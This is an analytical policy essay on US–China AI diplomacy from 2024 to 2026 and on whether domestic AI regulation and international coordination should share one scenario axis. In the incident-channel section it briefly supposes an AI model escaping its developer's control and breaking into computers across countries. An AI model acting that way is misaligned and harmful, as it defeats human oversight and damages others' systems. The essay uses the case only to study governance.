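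The government nevertheless used other powers to control releases. On 12 June, the Commerce Department's export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which it could not restore until 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at officials' request. Lawfare concluded that the United States now had a licensing system in practice.

The written federal rules required little of developers, but the executive could stop a release within days, so American regulation was not simply weak. Regulators had almost no independence, since political leaders decided each case. This makes it hard for Beijing to judge what American promises are worth, because it has no published rule to help it predict when Washington will restrain a company.

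California and New York went further and passed their own frontier AI laws. California's law requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office. In 2025 the Senate dropped a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation, but a state cannot represent the United States in talks with China.

China already had binding rules for generative AI services, though they dealt mainly with content. The Chinese government included a general AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but did not pass one. On 3 November 2026 its economic planning agency said that it would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). In DigiChina's specialist forum *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of Asia Society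 said that the Chinese government wants firmer rules for AI agents but also sees the agents as a chance to leap ahead of the United States.

The November announcement came after the Beijing and Washington summits, so a new Chinese AI law cannot have made those agreements possible. The law might partly result from the agreements, or from the same worries about AI that led to them.

### The Beijing summit

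Trump and Xi met in Busan in October 2025 and named AI as an area for possible cooperation. They went slightly further in Beijing in May 2026. Four days after the summit, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman said the two presidents had agreed that their governments should hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). This in effect revived the agreement to talk that Biden and Xi had made in 2023.

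New AI capabilities seem to have mattered more than new rules. A few weeks before the summit, Anthropic had given a limited group of users access to Mythos, a model that was very good at hacking. Lee wrote that Chinese officials first suspected the Americans of exaggerating, or of seeking a pretext to keep the technology from China. They later worried that American companies would develop powerful cyber tools, deny them to China and leave Chinese telecom networks exposed. Singer added that China had begun to invest more in AI safety. The Shanghai AI Laboratory had run its own tests for extreme risks, and the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said its results were similar to his company's.

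Singer's second point partly supports the view that capable domestic institutions help. If Chinese researchers can test for a danger themselves, their government does not have to rely on an American company's claims. But the laboratory does research and has no power over other developers, so the help came from its capacity to test models rather than from stricter Chinese rules.

The planned agenda was narrow. Researchers at Fudan University, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, list three topics: frontier models that fail or escape control, autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably, and attacks by terrorists or criminals using open-source models. They warn that political divisions in the United States, a hard line on China and disputes between agencies could limit what the talks achieved. These obstacles had not prevented the May agreement, which required nothing from Congress or the agencies.

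Chinese domestic politics was easier to see in the dispute over chips. The Trump administration had approved sales of Nvidia's H200 to Chinese companies, which wanted the computing power, but the Chinese government held up the purchases. According to Lee, security hawks in Beijing did not want the country to become more dependent on American technology, and deliveries would show whether they or the advocates of faster development were winning. In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described "a paucity of orders" and attributed it to China's efforts to build its own chips. The hawks had apparently prevailed for the time being. American approval was not enough to complete the sales, even though nobody in China held a vote on them.

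### The Washington summit and the incident channel

The dialogue agreed in Beijing took place as part of a trade negotiation. Vice-Premier He Lifeng met Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, in New York on 20 September. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the economic talks but has only one sentence about AI. Officials had planned the meeting as the first US–China dialogue on AI under Trump, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

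Trump and Xi met in Washington four days later. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, with another exchange due by November. The United States also promised "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" in its fact sheet, quoted in Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). China's Foreign Ministry confirmed the dialogue and the channel in a statement. ABC News reported that the governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their militaries.

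The announcement left out details the channel would need to work. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had said which incidents were serious enough to report or what each side would tell the other. Two months later, there was still no public information on who would staff the channel, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

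Even so, the channel requires more of domestic regulators than the Lima understanding did, because most serious incidents would probably begin at a private company. Suppose an American model escapes its developer's control and breaks into computers in several countries. US officials can warn Beijing only if they know about it, and under a largely voluntary federal system they may depend on the developer to tell them. California might find out before Washington. If Washington never found out, its failure to warn Beijing would be an involuntary defection, though Beijing might suspect a cover-up.

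The parties were therefore able to agree on the channel without a strong regulator, but they may need one to run it. There will be no evidence on whether they do until there is an incident to report.

### Seventeen senators who wanted more

The day before the summit, 17 Democratic senators, including Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, urged Trump to negotiate a formal agreement with China on frontier AI. They asked for standards for developing and testing models, monitoring, human control over autonomous systems, and technology to verify that both sides complied, according to the committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping* (2026).

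Trump said at the summit that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to a Reuters report in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

In most models of two-level games, a president wants a deal and a legislature may refuse it. Here some senators wanted a deeper deal than the president did. On the scale of AI limits used earlier, they might have accepted 50, while Trump preferred a limit close to 0. Giving them a veto would not have made a deep agreement possible, because Trump, like Wilson in 1919, could block a deal himself.

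The letter is weak evidence about what the Senate would approve. Seventeen senators are a quarter of the 67 needed for a treaty, and members of the opposition risk little by asking a president for something he is unlikely to deliver. The senators might have objected to the details of a real agreement, especially if verification had given China access to American data centres. But Congress was plainly not the reason the September agreement was so modest.

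### Shenzhen and military AI

Trump and Xi reached their understanding on military AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Lawder and Chiacu quote two descriptions of it that Bessent gave on CNBC the next day. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions".

A drone that picked its own target during a minor border clash would break the first version of the promise but might comply with the second. Even "involved" could mean that an officer approves each strike or that an officer approved the whole mission several hours earlier.

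The Chinese account was vaguer still. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for more coordination on AI safety and said that AI must always remain under human control. Xinhua did not mention military decisions. It also still used the term "artificial intelligence", although the White House had said in September that both countries would call it "super intelligence". This wording does not amount to a broken promise, but it is a reason to be cautious about agreements that only one side has described in detail.

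As in Lima, the promise concerned the two countries' own armed forces, so commercial regulators had little role in it. Trump was much less willing to restrict companies. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that he warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation.

The chip dispute also continued, as Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Bessent and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had differed publicly over how strict the restrictions should be, though Bessent played this down and said everyone would follow Trump's instructions. If he was right, the disagreement could matter only by changing Trump's mind, whereas an independent regulator in Lutnick's place could have refused those instructions.

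Nine days before the summit, Bessent had said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Such an exchange would demand more cooperation than a statement of principle, and officials who know how to test models would have to take part. But a country can share its methods without promising to use them, so the exchange would also fall well short of limiting what developers may build.

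### The Council of Europe convention

Unlike these understandings, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence legally binds the governments that ratify it. It is meant to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council's members negotiated it with the EU and 11 non-member states, including the United States, Canada and Japan.

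The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The EU signed that day, along with Andorra, Georgia, Iceland, Israel, Moldova, Norway, San Marino, the United Kingdom and the United States. Canada and Japan followed in February 2025 and Switzerland in March.

Of the first ten signatories, only the EU had a comprehensive AI law. Britain and the United States relied mainly on existing regulators and voluntary commitments. Canada signed about a month after its own AI bill had died in Parliament. China, which had binding rules on generative AI, did not take part in the negotiations, so the list of signatories also reflects who was invited.

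The Council of Europe's AI convention was easy to sign because it lets each government decide much of how to carry it out. Members must apply its principles to public authorities. For private companies, they can either apply the same obligations or address the risks through other suitable measures. Negotiators agreed on this choice after the United States and some other governments resisted binding rules for companies. The convention excludes national defence and does not require members to apply it to activities that protect national security, so it leaves out most of what the United States and China discuss with each other about AI.

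The treaty has no inspectors and no fines. Each member must report on its actions within two years of joining and regularly after that. It must also have a body that can oversee compliance independently and has the powers, expertise and resources to do so. A member without such a body would have to create one, much as the Chemical Weapons Convention required national authorities. But since members largely judge for themselves what meets this requirement, a government could probably satisfy the others with a small office.

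The convention comes into force only after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. The EU's AI Act seems to have helped with ratification, because it allowed the EU to approve the convention in 2026 on behalf of all its members. The Biden administration signed for the United States two months before the election that returned Trump to office. American ratification looks unlikely while the president opposes global AI regulation.

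This comparison slightly supports the view that domestic regulation makes agreements easier. The convention required little of the EU that the AI Act did not already require, so it was easy for the EU to ratify. But the convention matched the Act partly because of European bargaining, and other governments might not have accepted a text that followed the Act more closely.

### How the cases compare

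| Episode | Domestic rules at the time | Agreement | Legally binding? | View it fits best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | US duty to report very large training runs; Chinese registration and security assessments | None | – | Rivalry limits agreement |
| Lima, November 2024 | As in Geneva | Human control over nuclear weapons use | No | Domestic approval matters little |
| Beijing, May 2026 | No US reporting duty; binding Chinese rules, mainly on content | A government dialogue on AI | No | Domestic approval matters little |
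| Washington, September 2026 | Voluntary US testing, with occasional use of export controls; Chinese rules much as before | An incident channel and further talks | No | Domestic approval matters little for signing; capacity may matter for delivery |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | As in Washington, with faster AI legislation promised in China | Human involvement in military decisions | No | Domestic approval matters little |
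| Council of Europe, from 2024 | A comprehensive law in the EU; none in most other early signatories | Human rights rules for AI | Yes, after ratification | Mixed: no link with signing, some help with EU approval |

The American and Chinese agreements rule out the claim that governments need strong AI regulators before they can agree on anything. They provide much less evidence about agreements that would change what developers do, such as a limit on training runs, because the two countries have not reached one.

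The absence of a deep agreement is only weak evidence that such an agreement requires capable regulators. Suppose somebody thinks there is a 50 percent chance that it does. If it does, the chance of no deep agreement by the end of 2026 might have been 95 percent, given how weak the relevant institutions were. If it does not, the chance might still have been 85 percent, because three years is a short time and the two countries are rivals. Seeing no deep agreement should then raise the estimate from 50 percent to only about 53 percent. These figures are invented, but similar ones would give a similar result.

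The cases also don't show whether an independent regulator would block a deal with China. No American AI regulator had the legal power to veto one, and no Chinese regulator could have defied the party leadership. The Washington agreement is not evidence in favor of weak regulators, because a strong one would probably have accepted its terms too.

The United States reached three understandings with China in 2026, when it had a voluntary framework, after reaching none in Geneva in 2024, when it had a reporting duty. This is weak evidence that looser rules help, because several other things changed over the same period, and each offers a more direct explanation.

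### Other explanations for the pattern

Leaders' preferences changed most obviously. Trump was warm to Xi in Washington, even though he had escalated a trade war with China the year before. A vague understanding let him maintain good relations with Xi without slowing American companies. A president who was more worried about AI might have pressed for limits under the same domestic rules, and one who disliked Xi might have refused to discuss the channel.

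The governments were also bargaining about trade. At the Washington summit, they extended their trade truce by two months and kept working on lower tariffs for about $30 billion of goods in each direction. China agreed to import at least 10 million tonnes of American coal in both 2027 and 2028. Because the same officials handled trade and AI, a modest AI agreement was an easy way to make a summit look productive. Fudan University reported that the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank, had expected AI to serve this purpose. The trade talks may have done more for the AI channel than any AI regulator did. If so, the channel could suffer when the truce ends, even if the channel is working well.

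Growing alarm about AI could have produced both domestic rules and international talks. The Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) attributes the prominence of AI on the September agenda to concern about catastrophic risks. Mythos was released before both the Beijing agreement and the June executive order. If fear of more capable models caused both, regulation and negotiation would appear together even if neither helped the other.

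Finally, the evidence comes from very few cases. The five US–China meetings involved the same two governments, and four of them followed directly from earlier ones, so they are closer to one long negotiation than to five separate tests. Three took place within seven months under the same two presidents. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December 2026. American federal rules will still be largely voluntary then, so even a more ambitious agreement there would not show what a stronger regulator would have changed.

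## Whether regulatory capacity and coordination belong on one scenario axis

The diplomacy of 2023 to 2026 offers little evidence on how often strong AI regulators and deep international agreements occur together. Scenario writers still have to choose whether to put both on a single axis from weak to strong governance or give each its own axis.

### The case for a single axis

A set of scenarios can cover only a few uncertainties, because each one with two possible outcomes doubles the number of combinations. The first edition of the British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) had five axes, which gave 32 combinations. The office removed the implausible ones and asked experts to vote on the remaining 13, which left five scenarios. The 2026 edition has six axes and therefore 64 combinations, and a seventh axis would make 128.

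The common format of two axes and four scenarios is even more limiting. If domestic regulation takes one axis and international coordination takes the other, the format leaves out the speed of AI progress, which may matter more than either. Combining the two into a single "governance strength" axis would free the other axis for speed.

Putting regulatory capacity and coordination on one axis makes sense if they nearly always go together, and there is reason to expect this. A capable regulator makes a country's promises easier to believe, so other governments have more reason to sign an agreement. Agreements can also create regulators, as the Chemical Weapons Convention did. If each strengthens the other, countries should tend to have both or neither.

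The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives some support for this argument and a reason to doubt it. It notes that without strong coordination, countries find it harder to deal with companies that relocate to avoid strict rules. But coordination limits countries' freedom to experiment with regulation and to fit rules to their own institutions. An agreement could therefore hold back a good domestic regulator.

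The Government Office for Science moved constraints on AI development from its axis on ownership and access to its axis on capability, because they had "a more direct correlation" with capability. The same reasoning would justify putting regulatory capacity and coordination on a single governance axis if the two were correlated strongly enough.

### How published scenarios treat governance

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has come close to treating governance as a single factor. OECD (2024) built four scenarios around one "global governance system". One axis is whether that system achieves safety and responsibility, and the other is whether it achieves inclusion and access. The OECD chose these axes to reflect the main strands of the global policy debate. Because the axes measure what governance achieves, a world with strong national regulators could fall under the same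 scenario as a world with a strong treaty.

The framework behind *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, a set of scenarios from the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), merges regulatory capacity and coordination in a more specific way. One of its nine core factors is a "Multilateral AI Safety Agreement", which occurs if at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the EU and China, establish a binding treaty, formal agreement or "regulatory framework" that restricts the development of AI models above some threshold. This definition might therefore cover 20 governments with matching national rules, or 20 that signed a treaty they could not enforce.

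CFG reasons that effective governance will probably have to be global, because otherwise individual countries or developers can push ahead regardless of the risk to others. This is a good reason to make an international agreement one of the core factors, but it does not show that such agreements and strong national regulators occur together. CFG started with 25 factors and kept the nine that were most causally independent of one another. It does not list the strength of domestic regulators as a factor. The closest factor it lists is the 2024 American presidential election, which it set aside because the election mainly influenced other factors.

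CFG's two main axes are the speed of AI progress and whether one actor or several dominate development. Slow rule-making is a problem in every scenario in CFG's *The closing window for AI governance*, so it does not need its own axis.

The Government Office for Science's scenarios include a "global cooperation" axis. At one end, rivalry leads to conflict and disrupts the supply of AI hardware. At the other, countries still compete but agree on shared governance standards. The office left British policy out of the scenarios because government departments use them to test policies.

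A government has a strong reason to keep its own regulator off the axis. British ministers can decide how strong their regulator should be but have much less influence over whether the United States and China cooperate. If one axis covered both, ministers could test a plan for a stronger regulator only in worlds where cooperation had improved as well. They would not learn whether the plan still worked when cooperation failed.

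### How much a single axis leaves out

Domestic regulation and international coordination can share one scenario axis only if four conditions hold. The link between them must be strong. It must run in the same direction whether "strong regulation" means stringency, capacity or independence. The pattern must be the same in all the major powers. And no important decision can depend on futures that have one without the other.

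An invented example shows how strong the link would have to be for the two to share an axis. Suppose a scenario writer thinks there is a 50 percent chance of strong domestic AI regulation by 2035 and a 40 percent chance of serious international coordination. These figures do not determine the chance that both will occur, so the table gives three possibilities.

| Future | Strong link | Weak link | No link |
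|---|---|---|---|
| Strong regulation and coordination | 35% | 25% | 20% |
| Strong regulation, no coordination | 15% | 25% | 30% |
| Weak regulation, coordination | 5% | 15% | 20% |
| Weak regulation, no coordination | 45% | 35% | 30% |
| **Total for the two mixed futures** | **20%** | **40%** | **50%** |
| **Correlation** | **0.61** | **0.20** | **0** |

The correlation measures how much more often the two occur together than they would by chance. A correlation of 0 means no link, and 1 would mean that they always matched. By chance, both would occur in 50 percent of 40 percent of futures, or 20 percent. With the strong link they occur together in 35 percent, 15 percentage points more. Dividing 0.15 by the square root of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6 (about 0.245) gives a correlation of 0.61. With the weak link the excess is 5 points, so the correlation is about 0.20.

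A single axis covers only futures with both regulation and coordination or with neither. In this example, it omits 40 percent of the probability if the link between them is weak and 20 percent if it is strong, even though the strong link's correlation of 0.61 would be high for most questions in politics. Even the strongest possible link would leave out 10 percent, because regulation is more likely than coordination and must sometimes occur without it.

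A graded axis has a different problem. The Government Office for Science scores each of its axes from 1 to 5. If a writer averaged the scores for regulation and coordination, a world with excellent inspectors and no treaty (5 and 1) would get the same 3 as a world with a moderate amount of both (3 and 3).

Readers of published scenarios can rarely check how much probability has been left out. CFG considered giving its scenarios likelihoods and decided against it, and the Government Office for Science treated likelihoods as outside its scope. Both judged which combinations were plausible without giving a probability for each. That is sensible when nobody has good figures, but it makes it easy to drop a combination just because it is less familiar.

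### Why a high correlation is not enough

Regulation and coordination could increase together because alarm about AI causes both, as it may have done in 2026. CFG lists public backlash as something that would make a multilateral agreement more likely. It defines backlash as more than 70 percent of American, European and Chinese citizens wanting to shut down AI progress completely. A backlash on that scale would presumably produce strict domestic laws too.

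Suppose there is an even chance of such alarm, and that regulation and coordination have no effect on each other. The chance of strong regulation is 90 percent with alarm and 10 percent without it, and the chance of coordination is 75 percent with alarm and 5 percent without it. The overall chances are still 50 percent for regulation and 40 percent for coordination. Both occur in 34 percent of futures, regulation alone in 16 percent, coordination alone in 6 percent and neither in 44 percent. The correlation is about 0.57, almost as high as with the strong link in the table.

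In these totals, coordination occurs in 68 percent of futures with strong regulation and 12 percent of those without it. Building a strong regulator would not affect the chance of an agreement in this example, but a minister who saw only the totals might conclude that it would. A single axis would describe most of these futures correctly but mislead ministers about how to reach the better ones. An axis for public alarm would be more useful.

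A low correlation can also mislead, because opposite effects may cancel. Suppose the chance of coordination is 40 percent where the regulator is neither capable nor independent. Suppose also that capacity adds 15 points, because other governments trust the country's promises more, and that independence subtracts 15, because the regulator can refuse a deal. The chance is then 55 percent with a capable regulator that politicians control, 25 percent with an independent regulator that cannot test anything, and 40 percent again with a regulator that is both capable and independent.

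A researcher who compared regulators that had both properties with regulators that had neither would find no link. These effects are only illustrative. Independence can also help, as it probably did when bank supervisors negotiated the Basel Accord themselves. Whether it helps or hurts depends on the circumstances, which is another reason not to put all kinds of strength on one axis.

Even an unlikely mixed future may matter more for a decision than the likely ones. With the strong link, coordination without strong regulation has only a 5 percent chance, but in that future a government signs a limit on training runs and then finds that it cannot enforce the limit. Suppose this failure would do the country 100 points of harm, and training inspectors in advance would prevent it at a cost of 2 points. The inspectors would prevent 5 points of harm on average, which is more than they cost. A planner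 whose scenarios all had either both coordination and strong regulation or neither would not consider this case.

CFG left out futures in which powerful AI models are publicly available but nobody misuses them on a large scale. It said these futures were not unlikely, but that scenarios with misuse mattered more for policy. By the same standard, a writer advising on treaties should keep the future in which a government signs an agreement it cannot carry out, especially since the 2026 incident channel between the United States and China already carries that risk.

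### Which countries and which kind of strength

A governance axis usually describes the whole world, but regulators belong to particular countries. Suppose the United States and China each have an independent 50 percent chance of building a capable AI regulator. Both succeed in 25 percent of futures, neither in 25 percent, and only one in 50 percent. The axis has no clear place for the futures in which only one succeeds, even before the scenario writer considers coordination. Those mixed futures would be less likely if the two countries copied each other, but the scenario writer would have to argue that they will.

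Countries also differ in the kind of regulation they have. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S et al., 2026) compares seven countries and the EU. Japan's 2025 AI law has full statutory force but no fines for companies. Singapore's AI guidance is detailed but voluntary, and would get 2 on a five-point scale of legal force, while the main AI laws of South Korea and the EU would get 5. Prabhakar and colleagues stress that the lower score does not make the guidance worse in substance, since a voluntary text can describe good practice more clearly than a vague law.

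### When a measure already contains the answer

Researchers could test the link by comparing countries' regulation scores with their records on international cooperation. Some regulation scores already include cooperation, so researchers would need one that leaves it out.

Prabhakar and colleagues' framework has 25 criteria, each scored from 1 to 5, in five equally weighted categories. The "international harmonization" criterion, which covers international standards, cross-border data flows and cooperation with other governments, accounts for 4 percent of the total score. "Institutional capacity and authority", which includes a regulator's independence, staff and funding, accounts for about 3.3 percent. A country's score for national regulation therefore depends slightly more on its international alignment than on the capacity of its oversight bodies.

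Suppose one country scores 5 for institutional capacity and 1 for harmonization, while another scores 1 and 5. If both score 3 on everything else, the first gets a total of 2.99 and the second 3.01. The totals are almost equal, although only the first country can supervise its developers and only the second cooperates abroad.

The overlap can also create a correlation where there is no real link. If all 25 criteria had equal variance and were uncorrelated with one another, harmonization would still have a correlation of about 0.20 with the total because it is one of the criteria being added up. That is as high as the weak correlation in the earlier table.

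The overlap is larger in the World Internet Conference's assessment of 24 countries, which also counts international cooperation. If its six dimensions were uncorrelated and varied equally, their average would have a correlation of about 0.41 with the dimension that includes cooperation.

Prabhakar and colleagues' framework also gives credit for plans to make a country more self-sufficient in AI technology. If Putnam was right that self-sufficient countries accept fewer international deals, a country could raise its total score with plans that make agreement harder.

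Prabhakar and colleagues warn that equal totals can hide different strengths, and they advise readers to start with the separate results. That would largely solve the problem, because a researcher could compare the score for institutional capacity with the score for international cooperation. But their framework assesses what policies provide on paper, not whether officials enforce them. Prabhakar and colleagues also haven't yet applied it in full to any country's policies, so there are no results to compare.

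"Coordination" needs an equally careful definition, because the amount a researcher finds depends on whether they count memberships or working arrangements for warnings. The World Internet Conference found that 14 of the 24 countries had fairly stable arrangements for taking part in international bodies and sharing standards, but only seven had them for warning other countries about AI risks and holding joint exercises. At least seven countries therefore take part in international bodies without a stable way to pass on a warning.

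### Different tools at home and abroad

A government that regulates its own developers well may still lack what it needs to check compliance with a treaty. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* identifies the tools that best suit each purpose.

| Domestic regulation | Treaty with an international inspectorate |
|---|---|
| Cloud companies' records | Meters built into AI chips |
| Identity checks on customers who rent large amounts of computing power | Cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model |
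| Software that recognises AI training | Tamper-resistant processors that record what a chip does |
| Secure areas of a chip that can prove what it ran | Physical inspections |
| Licences for large training runs | Off-switches built into chips |
| | Controls on chipmaking equipment and materials |

The lists have no tool in common, though some tools can serve both purposes to a degree.

Tools for overseeing how people use finished models follow a similar pattern. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) assessed 20 of them. Seven were primary tools for domestic regulation and five for coordination between countries, but only one was on both lists. Two lists of those lengths picked at random from the 20 would share 1.75 tools on average, so the overlap is no greater than expected by chance.

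The technology behind 15 of the 20 tools is already in commercial use, but Ansari rated none of them adequate against a highly capable state that runs the AI system itself. That matters much less to a domestic regulator than to a government worried that a rival state will cheat.

Ansari wrote both of these studies and the ratings are largely one person's judgement, so the two are not independent evidence. A second person checked the readiness ratings for seven of the 20 tools in *Beyond Training* and agreed exactly on five. Different tools also don't necessarily produce different futures. The same engineers could work on both sets, and a government willing to pay for one might also pay for the other.

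Regulation and coordination may arrive at different times even if they are part of one process. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* recommends building domestic regulation first, then enforcement between pairs of countries, and finally a treaty with inspectors, with each stage building on the one before. This supports the idea that regulation leads to coordination, but it also implies that countries would spend years with domestic regulation and no treaty. Since the most demanding treaty tools are probably at least six years away, strong regulation without a verifiable treaty could be the normal case in scenarios set in 2030.

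That stage could also become permanent. Controls built into chips are practical only while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips, and the study estimates that this concentration could end between about 2032 and 2036. If the treaty tools arrive too late, countries may have good domestic regulators but no reliable way to check one another.

### Choosing between the remedies

Scenario writers have three main options.

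| Design | What it assumes | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| One axis | Regulation and coordination nearly always match | Omits futures with only one of them |
| Two axes | Nothing about the link | Takes space from another uncertainty |
| One axis with a stated link | Coordination has a different chance at each level of regulation | Relies on figures that may be guesses |

Combining regulatory capacity and coordination on one axis without qualification is hard to defend in a study of AI governance. Stringency, capacity and independence can have different effects, the major powers regulate differently, and decisions about treaties depend on the futures in which capacity is high and coordination is low, or the reverse. In a study of another subject, such as AI's effect on wages, these differences may matter too little to justify a second axis.

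*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) fits its axes to the problem by using three of six possible axes for each type of crisis. For a loss of control over AI, one of the three is whether AI has begun to improve itself. For cyberattacks, the paper drops this axis and uses others, including whether someone intends the harm. Similarly, a writer could put domestic and international governance on one axis in scenarios about jobs and separate them in scenarios about a treaty.

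Two axes are the safest choice when the user has to divide money between inspectors and diplomats, since the answer may depend on whether regulatory capacity or coordination is missing. The extra axis may also add less work than it seems to. CFG's nine yes-or-no factors allow 512 combinations and a tenth would allow 1,024, but CFG checked pairs and groups of three factors first, which let it discard many full combinations at once. If regulation and coordination were inseparable, this check would remove the futures with one but not the other, and the extra axis would add few scenarios. If many of those futures survived, the writer would know that merging the axes had been a mistake.

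The third option suits a writer who has no room for a second axis but does not want to hide the exceptions. Domestic regulation stays on the axis, and the writer states how likely coordination is at each end. With the strong link in the earlier example, the chance of coordination is 70 percent if regulation is strong and 10 percent if it is weak. With the weak link, the chances are 50 and 30 percent. The writer can then describe the more likely outcome at each end and add at least one scenario in which the link fails. A government deciding how strong its own regulator should be would do better to put coordination on the axis and test regulators of different strengths against it.

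The Government Office for Science similarly links AI capability and adoption. It generally assumes that people use AI more as it becomes more capable, but warns that limited access or legal barriers may prevent this. In the 2026 edition, it also gave job losses their own axis to avoid "conflating how widely AI is used with how it affects jobs". In governance, signing an agreement is likewise distinct from carrying it out. In the office's "Augmented Growth" scenario, allies agree on shared safety standards, but compliance remains difficult to verify. A single score for cooperation would not show this combination.

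A stated link between regulatory capacity and coordination is useful only if it refers to a particular kind of agreement. A writer might judge a promise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons about equally likely whether AI regulators are strong or weak, but judge an enforceable limit on training runs much more likely in one case than the other. The writer should also specify which country's regulator is strong and whether "strong" means strict rules, technical capacity or independence, so that readers can challenge the estimate.
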